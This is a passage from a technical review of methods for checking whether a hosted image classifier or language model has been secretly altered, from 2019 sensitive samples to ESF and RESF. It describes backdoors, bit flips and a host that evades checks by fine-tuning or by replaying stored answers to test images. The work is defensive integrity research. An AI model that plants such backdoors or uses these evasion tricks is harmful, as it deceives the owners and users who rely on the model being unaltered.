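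The last column also shows roughly how visible the attacks were on ordinary images. If 38 ordinary images miss the backdoor once in 10,000 checks, a single one must expose it about one time in five, so this backdoored model was some way from behaving exactly like the original on normal inputs. The stop-sign attacks changed the label of roughly one ordinary image in 18, and compression changed about one in 28. An attacker who took more care to preserve normal behaviour, as in the BadEngram attack of 2026, would make ordinary images less useful for detecting the change and might also get past some sensitive samples.

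Compression was the hardest change to detect. Lower precision adds only small rounding errors to the weights, which can partly cancel out. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to compression methods such as pruning relying on similar signals about which weights matter, and so not changing the weights that sensitive samples test. This may well be true of pruning, but the compressed model in the 2019 test had lower precision and no pruned weights.

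The compression figures also contradict each other. According to the missing rates above, eight samples let only 0.04% of compressed models through, but in their comparison with ordinary images, He and colleagues report needing 18 samples to reduce the missing rate to 0.1% and 25 to reach 0.01%. Sensitive samples beat ordinary images by either set of figures, but an owner mainly worried about compression should probably plan for 25 queries rather than eight.

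Retraining the compressed model did not make it much harder to detect. In the 2018 experiment, the compressed classifier lost about 3.6 percentage points of accuracy, and one sample detected it 50.29% of the time. The retrained 2019 version lost only 0.65 points, and one sample still detected it 51.07% of the time. A host can apparently restore a model's accuracy without restoring its answers to sensitive samples.

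Choosing samples for neuron coverage also helped. Against the first stop-sign attack, two samples picked at random from the pool detected 92.9% of altered models in 2018, while two picked for coverage detected practically all of them. The compression results also suggest that coverage helps. If each sample missed independently, all three would miss 11.7% of the time (0.4893³), but the measured rate was 4.72%, so the samples seem to detect changes that the others miss.

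He and colleagues also tried simpler ways of making an image unusual, by adding random noise, rotating it or distorting it. On the face model, all three detected more tampering than untouched photographs but less than sensitive samples. The altered images also looked less natural.

### What the API returns

The owner can detect more changes if the API returns more than the top label. In He and colleagues' tests with a single sensitive sample, the missing rate for the backdoor fell from 5.93% with the top label alone to 0.43% when the API also returned that label's probability to two decimal places. It fell to 0.21% with the probabilities of all classes to one decimal place, and to 0.00% with two. The top three labels without probabilities also brought it to 0.00%. That result is plausible because the lower-ranked labels often have similar probabilities, so a small change to the model can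 swap their order without changing the top label.

Rounded probabilities can be less useful than labels, however. In the 2018 tests, two samples detected the compressed model in 84.68% of cases when the check used the top label, but in only 69.92% when it used that label's probability to two decimals. According to He and colleagues, most of these probabilities rounded to 100% for both the original and the compressed model. The lower figure must come from comparing probabilities alone, because a check that also compared labels would detect at least as many cases as one that compared only labels. An owner should therefore compare everything the API returns.

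### Random changes and a prepared attacker

Besides the four purposeful attacks, He and colleagues tested arbitrary damage. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a randomly chosen share of the weights in a single-layer classifier that recognised 40 people's faces. When they changed 1% of the weights, sensitive samples detected more than 95% of the altered models. Detection improved when they changed more weights or used more samples.

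The sensitivity score suits this case best because it is an average over random changes. The changes were also probably quite large, since weights in trained networks are usually much smaller than 1. An attacker who edits one fact or plants one backdoor makes a very different kind of change.

The samples for this classifier were brighter than the original photographs, with many pixels at the maximum of 255. They may be brighter because, as in the two-weight model, the gradient is larger for larger inputs when the weights multiply the inputs directly. Gradient ascent therefore tends to brighten the image until clipping stops it.

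He and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows the method. This attacker generates sensitive samples from the original model and fine-tunes the altered model so that those samples no longer expose it. The attacker doesn't know the owner's samples, which come from different starting images. In tests on the two stop-sign attacks, the fine-tuning made the alteration easier to detect with the owner's samples, because it moved the weights even further from the original. The missing rate for one sample fell from 12.26% to 4.82% for the first attack and from 2.20% to 0.02% for the second.

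This result is encouraging, but it covers only one evasion strategy and two attacks on one small classifier. It does not apply to a host that recognises the test inputs and answers them using the original model.

### How far the results carry over

The largest network in these experiments, VGG-Face, has roughly 140 million weights. A language model with 100 billion weights is hundreds of times larger. The other networks had either seven layers or one. All were image classifiers, so the experiments don't show how the method would work on a model that generates text.

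He and colleagues computed sensitivity only for the weights in the last layer because they reasoned that every existing attack had to modify that layer. That was reasonable in 2019, but an attacker can now edit a fact in a middle layer of a language model, and a bit flip can occur in any layer. Samples built for the last layer can still detect such changes, because altering an earlier layer changes the last layer's inputs. The compression test is evidence of this, since it lowered precision across the whole network. But because the score covers only the last layer, it doesn't give the owner grounds to expect high sensitivity to changes in earlier layers.

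The claim of "guaranteed zero false-positives" holds only if the model always gives exactly the same output for the same input, which modern hardware does not ensure. Docena and colleagues allowed for this in 2021 by ignoring output differences below a threshold, because different machines and compilers round numbers differently.

Newer networks have been a harder test. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) adapted the code that He's team had released and applied it to three newer kinds of image classifier, each trained separately on three collections of images, for nine models in total. They made 30 altered versions of each model and measured how often the top label for a single input changed.

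| Type of change | Sensitive samples | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.01% | 0.24% |
| Targeted error | 18.88% | 0.86% |
| Backdoor | 30.61% | 6.44% |
| Up to five bit flips | 0.03% | 2.33% |
| Quantization | 18.76% | 21.09% |
| Pruning | 9.68% | 11.61% |
| Average | 12.99% | 7.09% |

Sensitive samples were still much better than ordinary images at detecting backdoors and targeted errors, the attacks an owner might fear most, but worse at detecting the other four kinds of change. These rates are for single inputs, so a set of several would catch more. Some of the changes were also deliberately tiny. For example, Hoque and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the last layer as soon as one test prediction changed. Even so, samples designed to detect changes in the last layer almost never detected that one.

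One likely reason is that a large gradient doesn't mean an input is near the point where its label flips. In the two-weight model, the input (3, 1) has a sensitivity of 10, far higher than that of any earlier example. Its output is 5, and adding 0.3 to w₂ raises it to 5.3. The label is "yes" both times, so an owner would notice the change only if they could see the numbers.

The released code may make this worse. According to Hoque and colleagues, its search maximises the gradient of a combined log-probability for a fixed group of classes, which is not quite the published formula. With two classes, the sum of the two log-probabilities responds most to a change in the logits when the model is nearly certain, and not at all when it is evenly split. A search based on that sum would favour inputs whose labels are hard to flip, whereas the published formula favours inputs on which the model is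 close to evenly split. It is unclear how much of the poor results is due to the method and how much to this version of it. Either way, an owner who sees only labels needs inputs close to a boundary between two classes, and *SDBF* reports that methods that aim for those boundaries detect tampering clearly better than methods based on gradients alone.

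## What did later methods for image classifiers improve?

Researchers after 2019 still compared the hosted model's answers to a few inputs with the reference model's, but they changed how the owner finds those inputs, and some let people other than the owner run the check. The earlier method, gradient ascent on the sensitivity score, can stall if it starts from the wrong image, often finds inputs that change the model's probabilities but not its labels, and requires access to the weights.

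### Searching with a solver

In the two-weight model, gradient ascent from (1, −0.5) never activates the second neuron, so it never finds an input that tests w₂. Docena and colleagues avoided this problem by searching with a constraint solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of conditions or proves that none exist. For example, an owner could ask for an input on which adding 0.3 to w₂ changes the output by at least 0.1. The neuron is inactive when x₂ is zero or negative, so the output changes only when x₂ is positive. The change is then 0.3x₂, so any x₂ of at least ⅓ meets the condition.

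With a solver, the starting point doesn't matter. The allowed inputs also don't have to form a convex set (one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points). Projected gradient ascent can fail when they don't. The owner can also add other conditions, for example that the image stay close to a real photograph and keep its original label.

Ideally, the owner would use an input that gives a different output on every possible altered model, but finding one takes too much computation. Docena and colleagues instead described one typical backdoor attack, which they assumed raises 30% of the last layer's weights by 0.05 to 0.25 and lowers the others or leaves them unchanged. An input built on this assumption may not reveal a different kind of attack.

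They tested the idea on small classifiers that distinguish stop signs from speed limit signs in 14-by-14-pixel greyscale images. For the smallest network, with 6,751 weights, the solver took about a minute to find a suitable image. On that image, the output probability of a backdoored copy differed from the original's by 7.4 percentage points, while a harmless change in numerical precision changed the probability by less than 0.001 percentage points.

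The method scales badly because each neuron can be active or inactive, so every added neuron doubles the number of cases. Even the smallest network has 60 such neurons, which gives about 10¹⁸ combinations. Docena and colleagues sped up the search by first assuming that each neuron behaves as it usually does on the training images, then dropping that assumption for the least predictable neurons, one at a time. This worked for networks with up to about 15,000 weights, but the solver ran out of resources on one with 25,000. VGG-Face, the largest network in the 2019 tests, has more than 5,000 times as many weights as that.

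In 2022 Kuttichira and colleagues applied Bayesian optimisation to the same search. This technique computes the score for a few inputs, fits a statistical model to predict the scores of others, and then tries an input whose predicted score is promising or very uncertain. It can jump away from a bad starting point and doesn't need the slope of the score. But it usually works best with few variables, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072.

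### Placing samples on a boundary

A better search for sensitive inputs doesn't help much if the API returns only labels and the label stays the same. Labels change most easily for inputs near the boundary between two classes. A classifier's inputs can be pictured as points on a sheet of paper, with a line across the middle separating "cat" above from "dog" below. Most ordinary photographs lie several centimetres from the line. If someone alters the weights and the line moves up by one millimetre, only the points within that millimetre change from "cat" to "dog". A test image half a millimetre above the old line therefore reveals the change, while one three centimetres above it does not.

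If the line had moved down instead, the test image would have stayed a cat. An owner who doesn't know which way the line will move should expect one such image to miss about half of these changes. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024) addresses this by using pairs of samples on opposite sides of the boundary. (A fragile watermark should break when the model changes, unlike an ownership watermark, which should survive.) In the two-weight model, (1.2, 0.4) and (1.25, 0.4) make such a pair, because the first output is 0.05 below the threshold and the second is 0.05 above it. A change that moves both outputs by more than 0.05 in the same direction flips one of the labels.

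Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, instead place samples where several classes meet. Suppose the sheet also has a region for "fox", and all three regions touch at one point. An image at that point has nearly equal probabilities for cat, dog and fox, and the reference model picks one by a tiny margin. If tampering then nudges the three scores at random, each class is equally likely to come out on top, so the label changes two times in three. With K classes, the chance is

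1 − 1/K,

which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. This simple calculation assumes that only those K classes compete. A large change to the model can bring in other classes and raise the chance.

Bai and colleagues prove a related result, but it supports less than it seems to. They measure sensitivity by the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities before and after tampering. If each probability changes by zero on average, the expected cross-entropy is

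−Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ,

where yᵢ is the original probability of class i. This quantity is the Shannon entropy, which measures how undecided the model is. It equals log K when K classes share the probability equally, so it rises with K. But it has exactly the same value when nobody has altered the model. The evidence that undecided inputs reveal tampering therefore has to come from experiments.

To build a sample, the later method starts with an ordinary image, takes its K most likely classes, and adjusts the pixels to maximise those classes' contribution to the entropy while limiting the total change to the image. Each step differentiates once, with respect to the pixels, whereas the 2019 method differentiates twice. On an Nvidia RTX 3090, a sample for a network with 25.6 million weights took 3.9 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for the 2019 method. A sample for a vision transformer with 306.5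 million weights, about twice as many as VGG-Face, took 8.4 seconds.

The detection tests used CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), German traffic signs and ImageNet. Bai and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor, flipped the single most damaging bit, and pruned 20% of the network before retraining it. In two very slight attacks, they also gave one training image a wrong label and fine-tuned either all the layers or just the last one.

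Using more classes made the last-layer attack easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, one sample detected it 35.7% of the time with two classes and 65.2% with ten. Both rates are below the 50% and 90% from the simple calculation, probably because some changes were too small to overcome the margin between the top classes. With five samples and enough classes, the checks flagged every tampered model in the tests.

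The 2019 method did slightly better in one comparison, on a backdoor attack that heavily changes the last layer. He and colleagues had designed their samples for that layer, and a single one beat a two-class boundary sample by 3.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on traffic signs. Boundary samples that involved more classes did better than the 2019 samples.

### Why a steep boundary is better

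An input close to a boundary can still fail to reveal a weight change, because the same change shifts the output much more for some inputs than for others. In the two-weight model, (1.2, 0.4) and (3, 4) both give an output of 2.00, which is 0.05 below the threshold. If an attacker adds 0.02 to w₂, the first output rises to 2.008 and the label stays "no", while the second rises to 2.08 and the label becomes "yes".

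The difference comes from the gradient. If g is the gap between an input's output and the threshold, the smallest weight change that can flip the label is about

g / ‖∇g‖,

where ∇g is the gradient of that gap with respect to the weights. For (1.2, 0.4) the gradient has a length of about 1.26, so the smallest such change is 0.04. For (3, 4) it has a length of 5, and a change of 0.01 is enough. The ideal test input therefore has a small gap and a large gradient. In a classifier with many classes, g is the gap between the scores of the top two.

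*SDBF* (short for Steep-Decision-Boundary Fingerprinting) looks for inputs with both properties. A boundary is steep where the outputs change quickly as the weights change.

The 2019 score already favors both properties to some extent, since it multiplies a factor for indecision by a factor for strong neuron outputs. But strong outputs can offset a confident prediction. In a two-class model, an input with a top probability of 90% scores higher than one with 50% if its neuron outputs are three times as strong, even though its label is much harder to flip. *SDBF* avoids this problem by targeting the boundary directly.

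*SDBF* also spreads its samples over different parts of the boundary, since tampering may move only some parts. This serves the same purpose as the 2019 method's selection of samples that activate different neurons. *SDBF* reports better detection than earlier label-only methods with less computation.

### Samples made without gradients over the weights

Another way to find an undecided input is to work on the predicted probabilities directly. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, began with an observation about training. A model may classify certain images correctly after one round of training and wrongly after the next, and its probabilities for these images are unusually even. They therefore alter ordinary images to make the probabilities more even, by minimising a weighted variance,

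D = Σᵢ (pᵢ − 1/n)² pᵢ,

where n is the number of classes. With ten classes, D is 0.81 when the model is certain of one class, 0.16 when two classes share the probability equally, and zero when all ten do. The finished samples resemble the ones that Bai and colleagues place where every class meets.

In practice, the owner needs the reference model to make Yin and colleagues' samples, although they call their method black-box because it uses only predicted probabilities. Each step also uses the gradient of D with respect to the pixels, which an ordinary API doesn't return. Somebody without the model could estimate that gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, but for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels this would take more than 12,000 queries per step, and the experiments ran up to 10,000 steps per image.

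The samples were sensitive to very small changes to a model. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned four classifiers on normal training data at a very low learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. Depending on the classifier, between 50% and 83% of the samples changed label, compared with less than 5% of ordinary test images.

Random noise gave more mixed results. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to all the weights changed the labels of 82% of the samples for a classifier of handwritten digits, but only 22% for one with 200 classes. If each sample has a 22% chance of changing label, independently of the others, an owner needs 19 samples to detect the change with 99% probability. The researchers did not test actual backdoors, arguing that gentle fine-tuning on normal data is harder to detect.

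Lin and Wu (2022), in *Verifying Integrity of Deep Ensemble Models by Lossless Black-box Watermarking*, found samples without using any gradients. They worked with ensembles, in which several classifiers vote on the label. Ensembles are awkward to check because an attacker can alter one classifier and the other two may outvote it. The method makes altered copies of each classifier and looks for images on which the copies disagree with the original:

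1. Make six altered copies of each of the three classifiers, by fine-tuning them or by pruning and then fine-tuning them.
2. Collect 10,000 candidate images, either random noise or pictures unrelated to the task.
3. For each classifier, count how many of its altered copies give the candidate a different label from the original.
4. Keep the candidate if at least four of the six copies disagree, for at least two of the three classifiers.

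About 11% of the candidates qualified. On most of the altered ensembles, well below 100% of these images kept their original label, even when only one classifier had changed. The changes would have been hard to detect from ordinary accuracy, because on CIFAR-10 the original ensemble scored 84.21% and the altered ones scored between 83.29% and 85.19%.

The test was fairly easy because it used the same types of attack that Lin and Wu had used to select the samples. A host could also easily recognise their candidates, because a service for reading handwritten digits rarely receives noise or photographs of trucks. When all three classifiers disagree, the ensemble picks one of their answers at random, so even an unaltered ensemble can give a different label from before. Lin and Wu allow for a small share of mismatches.

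*Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2024) also uses samples on which slightly altered copies disagree with the original. It comes from a different group than the 2019 paper by He and colleagues. Its public code, *BIV Benchmark* by CGCL-codes, covers 16 kinds of tampering, including ordinary updates such as continued training on new data, and unlearning, which makes a model forget part of what it learned. Testing against many kinds of tampering is particularly important for methods like these, because the owner chooses which altered copies to make and an attacker may alter the model differently.

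### Letting anyone run the check

Wang and colleagues designed PublicCheck for users who don't have the model. It also makes samples near a boundary, but it uses only the model's answers. An autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Adding noise to the code changes features such as texture or colour temperature, whereas the other methods change individual pixels. PublicCheck finds the smallest amount of noise that changes the classifier's label, then generates many images with about that much noise, some just inside the boundary and others just outside.

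Wang and colleagues tested these samples against three kinds of backdoor attack and against pruning. At the default noise setting, one sample detected 59% of tampered models on average, two detected 94.9%, and five detected all of them. If the samples' detections were independent, two would have detected about 83%, so the samples seem to complement each other, perhaps because they can lie on both sides of the boundary. At ten times the noise, a sample for a face classifier took about one second to make instead of nine seconds, but a check needed nine samples to detect every tampered model.

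PublicCheck detected backdoors about as well as the 2019 method and was better at detecting pruning. With two samples on CIFAR-10, it detected 98% of pruned models, compared with about 84.4% for the 2019 method.

A check that anyone can run has to use new samples each time. Otherwise, a host that has altered the model could pose as a user to get the test images and their correct labels, and store them in a table. It could then return the stored label whenever another user sent one of those images, and use the altered model for everything else. This is called a replay attack, and it doesn't require the host to keep the original model or learn to recognise tests in general, because the host only has to match images it has already seen. The attack fails when the samples are new because they aren't in the table.

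Single-use samples give the trusted server a lot of work. The developer sends it the original model, along with encrypted data similar to the training data, and the server uses this data to train the autoencoder once. It then has to keep producing samples, record the original model's answers and never send the same set twice. It must also keep the data secret, since a host that stole it could train a similar autoencoder and generate its own test samples to practise on.

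Bai and colleagues also rely on a trusted third party, but theirs only stores and distributes samples the owner made, so it never needs the model. They see little value in generating samples from the model's answers alone, because the owner has full access to the model. If somebody else generates the samples through an API, the model behind it may already be altered, and the fingerprint would then record the altered model's answers as correct.

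This objection is persuasive for most neural networks, especially because PublicCheck's own server receives the original model. PublicCheck is more useful when the model comes as a sealed program or has no gradients. Its ability to keep generating samples is a limited advantage, because a thousand of Bai and colleagues' samples would cover 200 single-use checks of five samples each, and the owner could make another thousand in about 65 minutes at 3.9 seconds per sample.

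The two groups also disagree about whose samples look more natural. Wang and colleagues found that about 25% of their unfiltered images met their standard, compared with 1% for the 2019 method. Bai and colleagues compared samples made from ImageNet photographs and found PublicCheck's changes much more noticeable. In one sample, a wolf had a distorted eye. An autoencoder may have more trouble with ImageNet's varied subjects than with faces.

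### How far the results can be compared

| Method | Access needed to make samples | Samples used | Tampering tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (He and colleagues, 2019) | Weights and their gradients | 1 to 25 | Backdoor, two stop-sign attacks, compression |
| Constraint solver (Docena and colleagues) | Weights | 1 | Backdoor |
| Intersecting boundaries (Bai and colleagues, 2024) | Gradients over pixels | 1 or 5 | Two backdoors, two single-image attacks, bit flip, pruning |
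| Even probabilities (Yin and colleagues) | Gradients over pixels | 100, scored individually | Fine-tuning, random noise |
| Disagreeing copies (Lin and Wu) | Altered copies of the model | About 1,100 | Fine-tuning, pruning with fine-tuning |
| PublicCheck (Wang and colleagues) | The model's answers | 1 to 10 | Three backdoors, pruning |

The published detection rates don't rank these methods fairly. Yin and colleagues report the share of samples that changed label, while Wang and colleagues report the share of checks that detected tampering. If each sample changes label half the time, a method scores 50% by the first measure and about 97% by the second, assuming five independent samples per check.

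The attacks also differ, even when they have the same name. To compress a model, He and colleagues stored its weights in 8 bits, while Wang and colleagues removed 15% to 24% of the weights. Fine-tuning on one mislabelled image changes a model much less than planting a backdoor that works more than 95% of the time. These differences probably explain why PublicCheck detected every attack with five samples in its own tests but missed some of the slightest changes in Bai and colleagues' tests.

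A detection rate of 100% can come from testing only a few altered models. Bai and colleagues ran 1,000 checks for each kind of tampering, but on only ten altered models, each checked 100 times with different samples. Detecting all ten is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with missing about a quarter of all models altered in that way.

Detection rates also don't measure false alarms. Harmless rounding differences can more easily flip the label of a sample that lies closer to a boundary, so an owner who chooses the most sensitive samples may get more false alarms. In *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this by designing samples that distinguish accidental changes from malicious ones.

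## How can answers be compared when a language model samples its words at random?

A language model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a changed answer does not prove tampering. The model answers the earlier test prompt with "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. If the owner records "Yes" as the expected answer, a check with five such prompts will find at least one mismatch 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), even if nobody has altered the model.

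Setting the temperature to zero should make the model pick its most likely token almost every time. But the provider's software does the sampling, and the owner can't be sure that it applies the setting. A zero-temperature answer also shows only which token was most likely. If tampering cut the probability of "Yes" to 50% and doubled that of "No" to 20%, the answer would still be "Yes".

While testing RESF, their own method for language models, Hu and colleagues also adapted two classifier methods, the 2019 sensitive samples and PublicCheck, by treating the most likely token as a class label. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, a single prompt from the adapted methods detected 11% to 15% of backdoored models. Ordinary prompts checked with RESF's own test detected slightly more, 14% to 24%. Hu and colleagues also report that the adapted methods often flagged unaltered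 models, but they give no rates.

ESF, a method Bai and colleagues published in 2025, records a set of tokens that the reference model might plausibly produce and flags any token outside that set. RESF, which came from largely the same team a few months later, also sends each prompt many times and compares how often each token appears.

### How ESF finds sensitive prompts

A language model chooses its next token much as a classifier chooses a label, except that Llama 3, for example, has about 128,000 tokens to choose from. The last layer receives a list of numbers called the hidden state, h, and computes a logit for each token i by multiplying h by that token's weights:

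zᵢ = wᵢ·h.

The 2019 method's search had to differentiate twice, which is expensive for a model with billions of weights. ESF avoids one of these steps. The gradient of zᵢ with respect to wᵢ is simply h, and the other tokens' weights don't affect zᵢ at all. For a vocabulary of |V| tokens, the sensitivity of all the logits to the last layer's weights is therefore

S = √|V| × ‖h‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state. With four tokens and h = (3, 4), the length is 5 and S is 10. The vocabulary doesn't change, so the owner only has to find prompts that make h longer. The model computes h anyway whenever it reads a prompt, and the search differentiates just once, with respect to the prompt.

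On two Nvidia H20 GPUs, making one prompt for Llama 3 8B took 299 seconds this way, compared with 1,017 seconds using the gradients of all layers. Across five models, the shortcut saved about 72% of the time and 37% of the memory. Bai and colleagues made 2,500 candidate prompts per model, which would still take nearly nine days at 299 seconds each if the owner made them one after another.

The formula covers only the last layer. Bai and colleagues argue that a prompt that makes one layer more sensitive also makes the others more sensitive, as long as no layer shrinks its input to almost nothing. In a run of 1,000 steps on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the layers' sensitivities rose together, but using the gradients of all layers produced somewhat better prompts. For backdoors in the last three layers, one such prompt detected 62.2% of altered copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 47.6% for a prompt based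 on the last layer alone. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 98.0% and 95.8%. With five prompts, both approaches detected nearly every copy.

A bigger concern is that the formula describes logits, but users see tokens sampled from probabilities. ESF leaves out the indecision factor in the 2019 score, so it can favour a prompt whose answer is very hard to change.

The formula may also overstate how much h can be lengthened. The models in these tests all have a normalisation step just before the last layer, which rescales every hidden state to a standard length and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Hidden states can therefore differ in length at the last layer only because of those factors. The theory is a rough guide at best, and the main evidence for ESF is its test results.

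### Flagging tokens outside a recorded set

Bai and colleagues keep the 500 most sensitive of the 2,500 prompts. For each one, the owner records the reference model's 50 most likely next tokens. To run a check, the owner sends the prompt to the API, splits the reply into tokens with the model's tokenizer, and looks at the first one. If it isn't among the recorded 50, the check reports tampering. A check that uses several prompts reports tampering if the first token of any reply is outside the 50 recorded for its prompt.

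If the service samples only from its 50 most likely tokens or fewer, this rule gives no false positives except those caused by rounding differences between machines, because an unaltered model otherwise never produces a token outside the recorded set. But the rule ignores how often each recorded token appears. It would miss tampering that swapped the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", since every answer would still be in the set.

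The choice of prompts also matters because, as with classifiers, a change to the last layer's weights at right angles to a prompt's hidden state has no effect on the output for that prompt. A prompt whose hidden state points in another direction is more likely to reveal the change. ESF therefore picks the first prompt at random, then repeatedly adds the prompt whose hidden state is farthest from the closest one already chosen. If the hidden states were points on a line at 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the first pick was 1, the next two would be 9 and then 4.

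Spreading the prompts out improved detection. For backdoors in the last three layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, two randomly chosen prompts detected 61.6% of altered models, while two spread-out prompts detected 88.2%.

Bai and colleagues tested ESF on five models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights. They altered the models by fine-tuning them on 5,000 ordinary instructions, planting backdoors, quantizing the weights to 8 or 4 bits, or replacing one model with another. With a single prompt, ESF detected at least 43.4% of altered models for every combination of model and tampering. The lowest rate was for Qwen2.5-7B quantized to 8 bits. With five prompts, ESF detected at least 99.2%. Each rate for fine-tuning or backdoors comes from only ten altered models, as in the tests of boundary samples on classifiers.

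Checking more tokens of each reply improves detection without extra queries. For the same backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using one prompt, checking only the first token detected 47.6% of altered models, while checking the first three detected 62.4%. Later tokens are each slightly less useful, because they depend on the random tokens before them and the recorded set must allow for more possibilities.

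### What happens when the service samples more freely

The owner may not know how the provider samples, so Bai and colleagues also tested ESF on backdoored copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B under four sampling settings. In the loosest, the service drew from its 100 most likely tokens with top-p at 95%, while the recorded sets held only 50 tokens. With five prompts, ESF detected at least 96.8% of altered models. An unaltered model sometimes produced a token ranked between 51 and 100, outside the recorded set, and the false positive rate was 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five.

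The 2.8% false-alarm rate is incompatible with ESF's rule. If one outside token is enough for an alarm, adding four prompts can only add alarms, so the rate with five prompts must be at least the 11.2% for one prompt. It would be about 45% if false alarms were independent across prompts (1 − 0.888⁵). The detection rate does fit the rule, since one prompt detected 47.8% of the models with altered last layers, which implies 96.1% for five independent prompts. A check this sensitive would probably also flag an unaltered model nearly half the time.

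An owner who uses ESF should therefore find out the loosest top-k setting the service allows and record sets of at least that many tokens. On services with no top-k limit, the false positive rate for one prompt would be at least 11.2% with the same prompts and temperature, since tokens ranked below 100 could also appear.

The results for tighter sampling are also odd. When the service drew from only ten tokens, one prompt detected 98.2% of the models with altered last layers, compared with 59.8% when it drew from 50. With a fixed set of 50 recorded tokens, tighter sampling should make detection less likely, because small changes to a model mostly reshuffle tokens around the 50th place, and a service limited to its top ten never picks those. The results would make sense if the recorded sets had also shrunk, but Bai and colleagues describe them as fixed.

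### How RESF chooses its prompts

The owner has to send the same prompt repeatedly and count the answers to notice a change in their frequencies. Hu and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the hosted weights θ equal the original weights θ₀, and the alternative is that θ = θ₀ + Δ for some nonzero change Δ.

How quickly the owner can tell the two apart depends on the KL divergence between the reference probabilities p and the altered ones q:

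D(p‖q) = Σ p_y log(p_y / q_y),

where the sum runs over all tokens y. It measures how much evidence an average answer provides. If tampering changes the probabilities from 60, 30 and 10 to 40, 40 and 20, D is about 0.09 with natural logarithms. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of 4.6, so the owner would need about 50 answers to build up that much evidence.

The owner can't compute D without knowing the attacker's change. For small changes, however, D is approximately

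½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, depends only on the prompt and the reference model. A prompt with a large F is sensitive to changes in general. The usual measure of its size is the trace,

tr F = Σ ‖∇p_y‖² / p_y,

which requires a separate gradient for each of the 100,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary. RESF instead uses the gradient of the entropy, H = −Σ p_y log p_y. Entropy is a single number, so it has a single gradient. Hu and colleagues show that

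tr F ≥ ‖∇H‖² / (log |V|)².

One step of the proof assumes that |1 + log p_y| never exceeds log |V|, which is false for very rare tokens. The inequality still holds because these tokens have little weight in the average.

However, a prompt can have a large trace even if its entropy gradient is small. Suppose only two tokens are possible, their logits differ by g, and the more likely one has probability p. The Fisher information about this gap is p(1 − p), which is highest when the two tokens are tied. The gradient of the entropy with respect to the gap has size |g| × p(1 − p), which is zero at a tie and highest when the top token has a probability of about 82%. RESF therefore steers away from ties, where a small change in the gap would shift the probabilities most.

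The full objective also subtracts a penalty for entropy:

J = ‖∇H‖ − λH,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This favours prompts with one dominant answer, which should keep false alarms low. It also improved detection. On backdoors planted by fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one prompt detected 89.4% of altered models with the full objective, 64.3% with the gradient alone and 42.9% with the penalty alone.

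Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so the search has two stages. The first takes 500 steps to adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The second takes 200 steps to find real tokens that preserve the sensitivity. The resulting 20-token prompt looks like gibberish, as ESF's prompts do. Making 100 prompts for a model with 7 billion weights took about eight hours on two H20 GPUs, because RESF still has to differentiate twice and can handle only one prompt at a time.

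### RESF's two rules

The owner records the reference model's next-token probabilities at a temperature of 0.7 and keeps every token with a probability above 1%. The total probability of all other tokens is p_out. The owner then sends the same prompt to the hosted model up to 100 times.

Rule E raises an alarm if an outside token appears too early. If α is the chance of a false alarm that the owner will accept, the rule applies to the first

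N = ⌈log(1 − α) / log(1 − p_out)⌉

answers, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 0.1% of the probability outside the recorded set and an alarm budget of 1%, the fraction is 10.05 and N is 11. An outside token within 11 queries therefore raises the alarm. If tampering has increased the outside probability to 20%, Rule E will detect it 91% of the time (1 − 0.8¹¹). If the outside probability is only 1%, the rule will detect it about 10% of the time.

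Rounding up exceeds the budget slightly, since an unaltered model produces an outside token within 11 answers 1.09% of the time. The excess is much larger when p_out is above α. If 5% of the probability is outside the set, the fraction is 0.2, N rounds up to 1, and the first answer gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Rounding down would keep the rule within its budget, but it would set N to 0 and switch the rule off for prompts where p_out is above α.

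Rule P starts after 30 answers and checks whether a different temperature could explain the counts. Since a new temperature only raises the recorded probabilities to a power β and rescales them, the test works like this:

1. Find the β that best fits the counts so far.
2. Calculate how often each token should have appeared with that β.
3. Compute Pearson's statistic, χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.
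4. Raise the alarm if χ² is above a threshold. Otherwise, send another query and repeat.

Suppose the recorded probabilities are 60% for "Yes", 30% for "Sure" and 10% for "No", and 100 answers contain 78 "Yes", 20 "Sure" and 2 "No". With β = 2, which corresponds to half the temperature, the expected counts are almost identical to these, so the test raises no alarm. Now suppose the counts are 75, 10 and 15 instead. "No" is more common than "Sure", and a change in temperature alone can't make it the more likely answer. The best β is about 1.17, which gives expected counts of 64, 28 and 8. The statistic is about 20, well above the threshold of 14.5 for three recorded tokens.

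The threshold is this high because Rule P tests the counts up to 71 times, once after each answer from the 30th to the 100th. Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely, so Hu and colleagues divide the allowed false alarm rate of 5% by 71.

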